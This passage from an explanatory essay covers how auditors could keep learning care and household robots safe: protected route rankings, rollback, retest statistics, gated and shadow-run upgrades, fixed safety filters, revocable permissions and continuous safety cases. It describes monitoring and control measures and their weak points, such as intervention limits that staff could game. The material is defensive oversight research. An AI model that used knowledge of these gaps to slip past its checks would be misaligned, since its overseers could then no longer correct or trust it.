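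The auditor can therefore forbid any update that ranks the route past the person above the route over the laptop. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar rule, which would forbid any update that makes a safety-critical skill worse, even if it improves the robot's average performance. They know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule. Choosing which rankings to protect will be difficult. For example, a rule that the robot must never prefer a route closer to a person would stop a resident from teaching it to bring the cup within reach.

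An auditor could also track the safer route's lead, which shrinks from 0.15 points at *w* = 1.5 to 0.03 at *w* = 1.9, and so detect the problem before any ranking reversed.

Some scenes should stay hidden from the maker, who could otherwise tune the robot to pass them. The auditor should also run the robot's planner to get its best route in each scene, in case the list of routes being tested omits the worst one. New scenes should come from real failures. Eide and Holt's *ARC-2* requires that when a confirmed failure leads to recertification, the recertification include that failure as a test.

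This comparison also works, less precisely, for a robot without a readable objective. The auditor can run the old and new networks in the same simulated kitchens and see which way the robot goes with each, but can't tell how close the choice was.

### Going back to an earlier version

If the objective is a list of weights, restoring an earlier version takes one command. But if the robot has reached version 60, restoring version 41 to undo a bad update in version 42 also discards the eighteen updates after it. One of those may have taught the robot to keep away from somebody's sore arm, so an old version has to pass the current tests before it returns to service.

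The rollback can also fail. In simulated tests in *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), it worked in 79.8% of cases where a robot's behaviour had drifted after an upgrade. A robot therefore needs a safe fallback for when rollback fails.

A robot that freezes while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair could cause the injury the audit was meant to prevent, so Eide and Holt separate withdrawing a robot's permission from stopping its motors. In their procedure, the robot first returns the patient to a supported position and then hands over to a qualified person. To regain permission, the robot works for a period with a human confirming each consequential action, then goes through a supervised trial, and then an audit of what went wrong.

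### Why nobody can fully retest every update

Suppose a robot fails on one trip in 1,000, and the trips are independent. The chance that it completes *n* test trips without a failure is

0.999ⁿ

If a robot fails on 1 in 1,000 trips, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trips is about 5%. An auditor who sees 3,000 trips without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trip fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 trips with no other failures to be equally confident. This standard isn't very strict, since a robot that makes ten trips a day and fails once in 1,000 will fail about every hundred days.

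A test of 3,000 trips at two minutes each takes 100 hours. A robot that updates its objective every hour would have changed it 100 times by the end of the test. Testing every version would take 100 test robots running around the clock for each household, because each household's robot has a different objective.

Testing in simulation is faster than testing on the real robot, but 3,000 simulated runs without a failure only put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator. Nguyen and colleagues add that simulator checks become less reliable as wear makes the real robot differ from the simulated one.

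Smaller tests support much weaker claims. Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, propose certifying care robots separately for each task. For wheelchair transfers, they ask for force measurements from at least 20 complete transfers, and acknowledge that 20 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. They allow no missed falls but ask for only 15 simulated falls, and passing that test is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 19%. They treat these numbers as a minimum for a pilot and expect more evidence to accumulate in service. That works if the robot stays the same, but if its objective changes every week, last month's clean transfers are evidence about an earlier objective.

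### Testing less often, or testing something that stays put

A maker can save up learned changes and test them together. One test robot can complete 3,000 two-minute trips within a week, so weekly retesting is feasible if the whole fleet shares one version. Thousands of households with separate objectives would need checks that require less testing.

Qin and colleagues tested a series of checks that each upgrade had to pass before it could control a simulated robot arm. They ran six rounds of upgrades, repeating each with 15 random seeds. Each new version had to fit the existing software and safety rules, then pass tests in isolation. It then went through a shadow run, in which it worked out what it would do while the old version kept control. Monitoring continued after the new version took over.

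Without the gates, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With them, it completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. The shadow runs also exposed regressions that the isolated tests had missed, which Qin and colleagues put at 40%. The upgrades were new versions of skills, some of which the researchers had deliberately made faulty, so the 60% is a poor guide to how often ordinary corrections would lead to unsafe activations. The drop of 5.5 percentage points in task completion is more useful, as a warning that gates can also reduce how much a robot gets done.

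The auditor could also approve a range of weights in advance. In the scene with the seated person, the protected ranking holds as long as *w* is below 2, so the auditor could let the robot set *w* anywhere between 0 and 1.9. Only the two ends of the range need testing, because the difference between two routes' scores is linear in *w*, so a ranking that holds at both ends holds throughout. With several weights, the auditor sets each one to the end of its range that is worst for the safer route and checks that single combination. One short calculation for each pair of routes then covers every future update within the ranges.

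A neural network has no such shortcut, and the calculation covers only the listed routes. Eide and Holt recommend a pre-approved envelope for any robot that keeps learning, modelled on the American plans for medical devices. They define compliance as the distance between the robot's current state and a certified region, but concede that nobody can compute this distance as a single number, so monitors would have to rely on several indirect measurements.

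The approach that takes the least work is to make the main safety claim about something that feedback doesn't change. If the claim is that a fixed filter stops the arm before it hits anyone, whatever the objective, the auditor can use the 3,000 trials to test the filter with objectives chosen to trigger it. That evidence still applies after the next update. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar division in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They would treat the large learned model as untrusted, check what passes between it and the rest of the system, and have a simple verified controller take over when a monitor detects danger. This is a research agenda that they have not tested on a robot.

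Learning can change conditions that the filter's test results depend on, such as the robot's speed, so each log entry should also list any filter tests that the update has made out of date. The objective needs its own tests too, because a filter that prevents collisions won't stop the robot from delivering a cup with the wrong tablets in it.

An auditor's report should separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) does. The calculation over a range of weights is a formal guarantee for the listed routes, and the 3,000 trips are statistical evidence. A video of the robot going round a laptop is empirical evidence, and shows little about how the robot behaves at other times.

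### Permission that a robot can lose

*ARC-2* and *CRAB-H* both extend a scheme that Eide and Holt (2026) proposed two months earlier in *ARC*. Eide and Holt work at Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems, and they disclose this commercial interest in the later papers. Under ARC, permission applies to one robot doing one kind of task at one site, and robots that learn more freely are allowed less autonomy.

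| How the robot learns | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Limited high autonomy |
| Through tested releases only | Limited high autonomy |
| On site | Conditional autonomy |
| From other robots in the fleet | Supervised work on set tasks, unless each site gates its updates |

A care-home robot that learns from being pushed would fall in the third row. To qualify for conditional autonomy, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved serious incident. If its record later falls short, it automatically loses that permission and drops one level.

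A certificate that lapses automatically suits a changing robot better than one that lasts five years, but the intervention limit gives less assurance than it appears to. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows exactly one in 400 hours. By a calculation like the earlier one, one intervention in 400 hours is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit.

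Counting interventions is also awkward for a robot that learns from them. ARC counts interventions caused by the robot's behaviour, which would include many of the corrections it needs. A care home that wants to keep its permission therefore has a reason to discourage staff from correcting the robot. The robot would also look safe if residents were too frail to push it.

*CRAB-H* limits how much of an assessment must be repeated. In its example, a robot that fails only on detecting falls is retested only on that, with at least 15 new scenarios. This makes sense if the repair affects nothing else, but learned changes often have side effects, as when a push meant to correct the robot's behavior around a laptop also lowers the cup it is carrying. Where evaluators can't agree on a score, such as whether a transfer respected the patient's dignity, *CRAB-H* replaces the test with human supervision.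 Doing the same for objectives seems sensible, since auditors will disagree about some rankings.

None of this has been tested. The care-home case in *ARC* is an illustration, *CRAB-H* does not evaluate any robots, and Eide and Holt call the lack of empirical validation the most important gap in *ARC-2*.

### Safety cases that stay open

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim that the coffee robot won't scald anyone might depend on two other claims, that the filter stops the arm in time and that *w* stays below 1.9. If *w* reaches 2.2, the claim about *w* is false, but the evidence for the filter may still be valid.

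*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers could keep such an argument current. Monitors reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails or when confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 0.95. An impact analysis then sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, prioritizing them by danger and the cost of the work. This is more careful than repeating only the failed test, because recorded links show which other claims depended on the same evidence.

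The researchers, from the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, have built only the part that works before deployment. They demonstrated it on an illustrative robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. They have designed but not built the parts that would matter most for a learning robot, which are monitoring in service and repair after a change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles for AI systems in general: more live evidence than anyone can process, the computing needed to revise arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools.

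### Readiness criteria for industrial models

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) gives factories a more practical tool, a list of 149 criteria for deciding whether a large pretrained robot model is ready for industry. The criteria cover matters such as safety, response time and integration cost. The researchers, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, applied all 149 to 324 models. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements under deliberately conservative rules, and the researchers checked the procedure against experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria.

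Unlike ARC, this framework has had a large trial, but on a different problem. It rates a model once, so a warehouse can use it to choose which model to start with. It has no procedure for checking whether a worker's later correction made the robot less safe.

### Privacy, opaque networks and slow approval

A log that lets an auditor replay a correction also contains private information about the household. It shows who was in the kitchen at 07:42, and a weight in the robot's objective that keeps the cup on the left may reveal that someone has a bad shoulder. The laptop entry needs only forces, distances and a name, which could be replaced with a code, so it requires no video. Logging only corrections also produces little data. Five corrections a week for five years make 1,300 entries, whereas Eide and Holt calculate that logging one reading a second over the same period would produce about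 150 million readings for each quantity measured.

However, an auditor can't understand some corrections without pictures. For wheelchair transfers, Eide and Holt limit recording to 90 seconds and forbid storage without the patient's renewed consent, but in *ARC-2* they want raw logs that nobody can alter. A maker could reconcile the two by storing personal recordings separately and putting only their cryptographic fingerprints in the permanent log. Deleting a recording would leave the log intact, but the auditor could no longer replay that correction. In a home with an abusive partner, even the coded names would need protection, because either partner could easily work out who had pushed the robot away.

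Comparing a neural network's behaviour on fixed scenes can reveal that the network has changed, but it can miss a change that appears only when, say, the laptop is closed and the light is poor. Nguyen and colleagues favour keeping learned changes outside the main network where possible. If the reward is written as code, for example, an auditor can compare two versions line by line. Makers still have good reasons to retrain networks, because retraining improves skills, but they could keep household preferences in a readable penalty or rule and put only the retrained skills through the slower tests.

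Users may suffer most from slow approval, because they have to keep repeating a correction while it waits to be approved. Pre-approved ranges avoid this delay for ordinary preferences. Outside those ranges, only requests that loosen a protection need to wait. Similarly, *ARC-2* lets a robot's permissions shrink automatically but grow only after human review.

Some people will have needs the auditor didn't expect. Someone who can't stretch out an arm, for example, may need the cup closer than the range allows. These people will wait longest for the robot to adjust, and some will stop correcting it when nothing happens. The log would then show a week without complaints, which an auditor could easily mistake for satisfaction.
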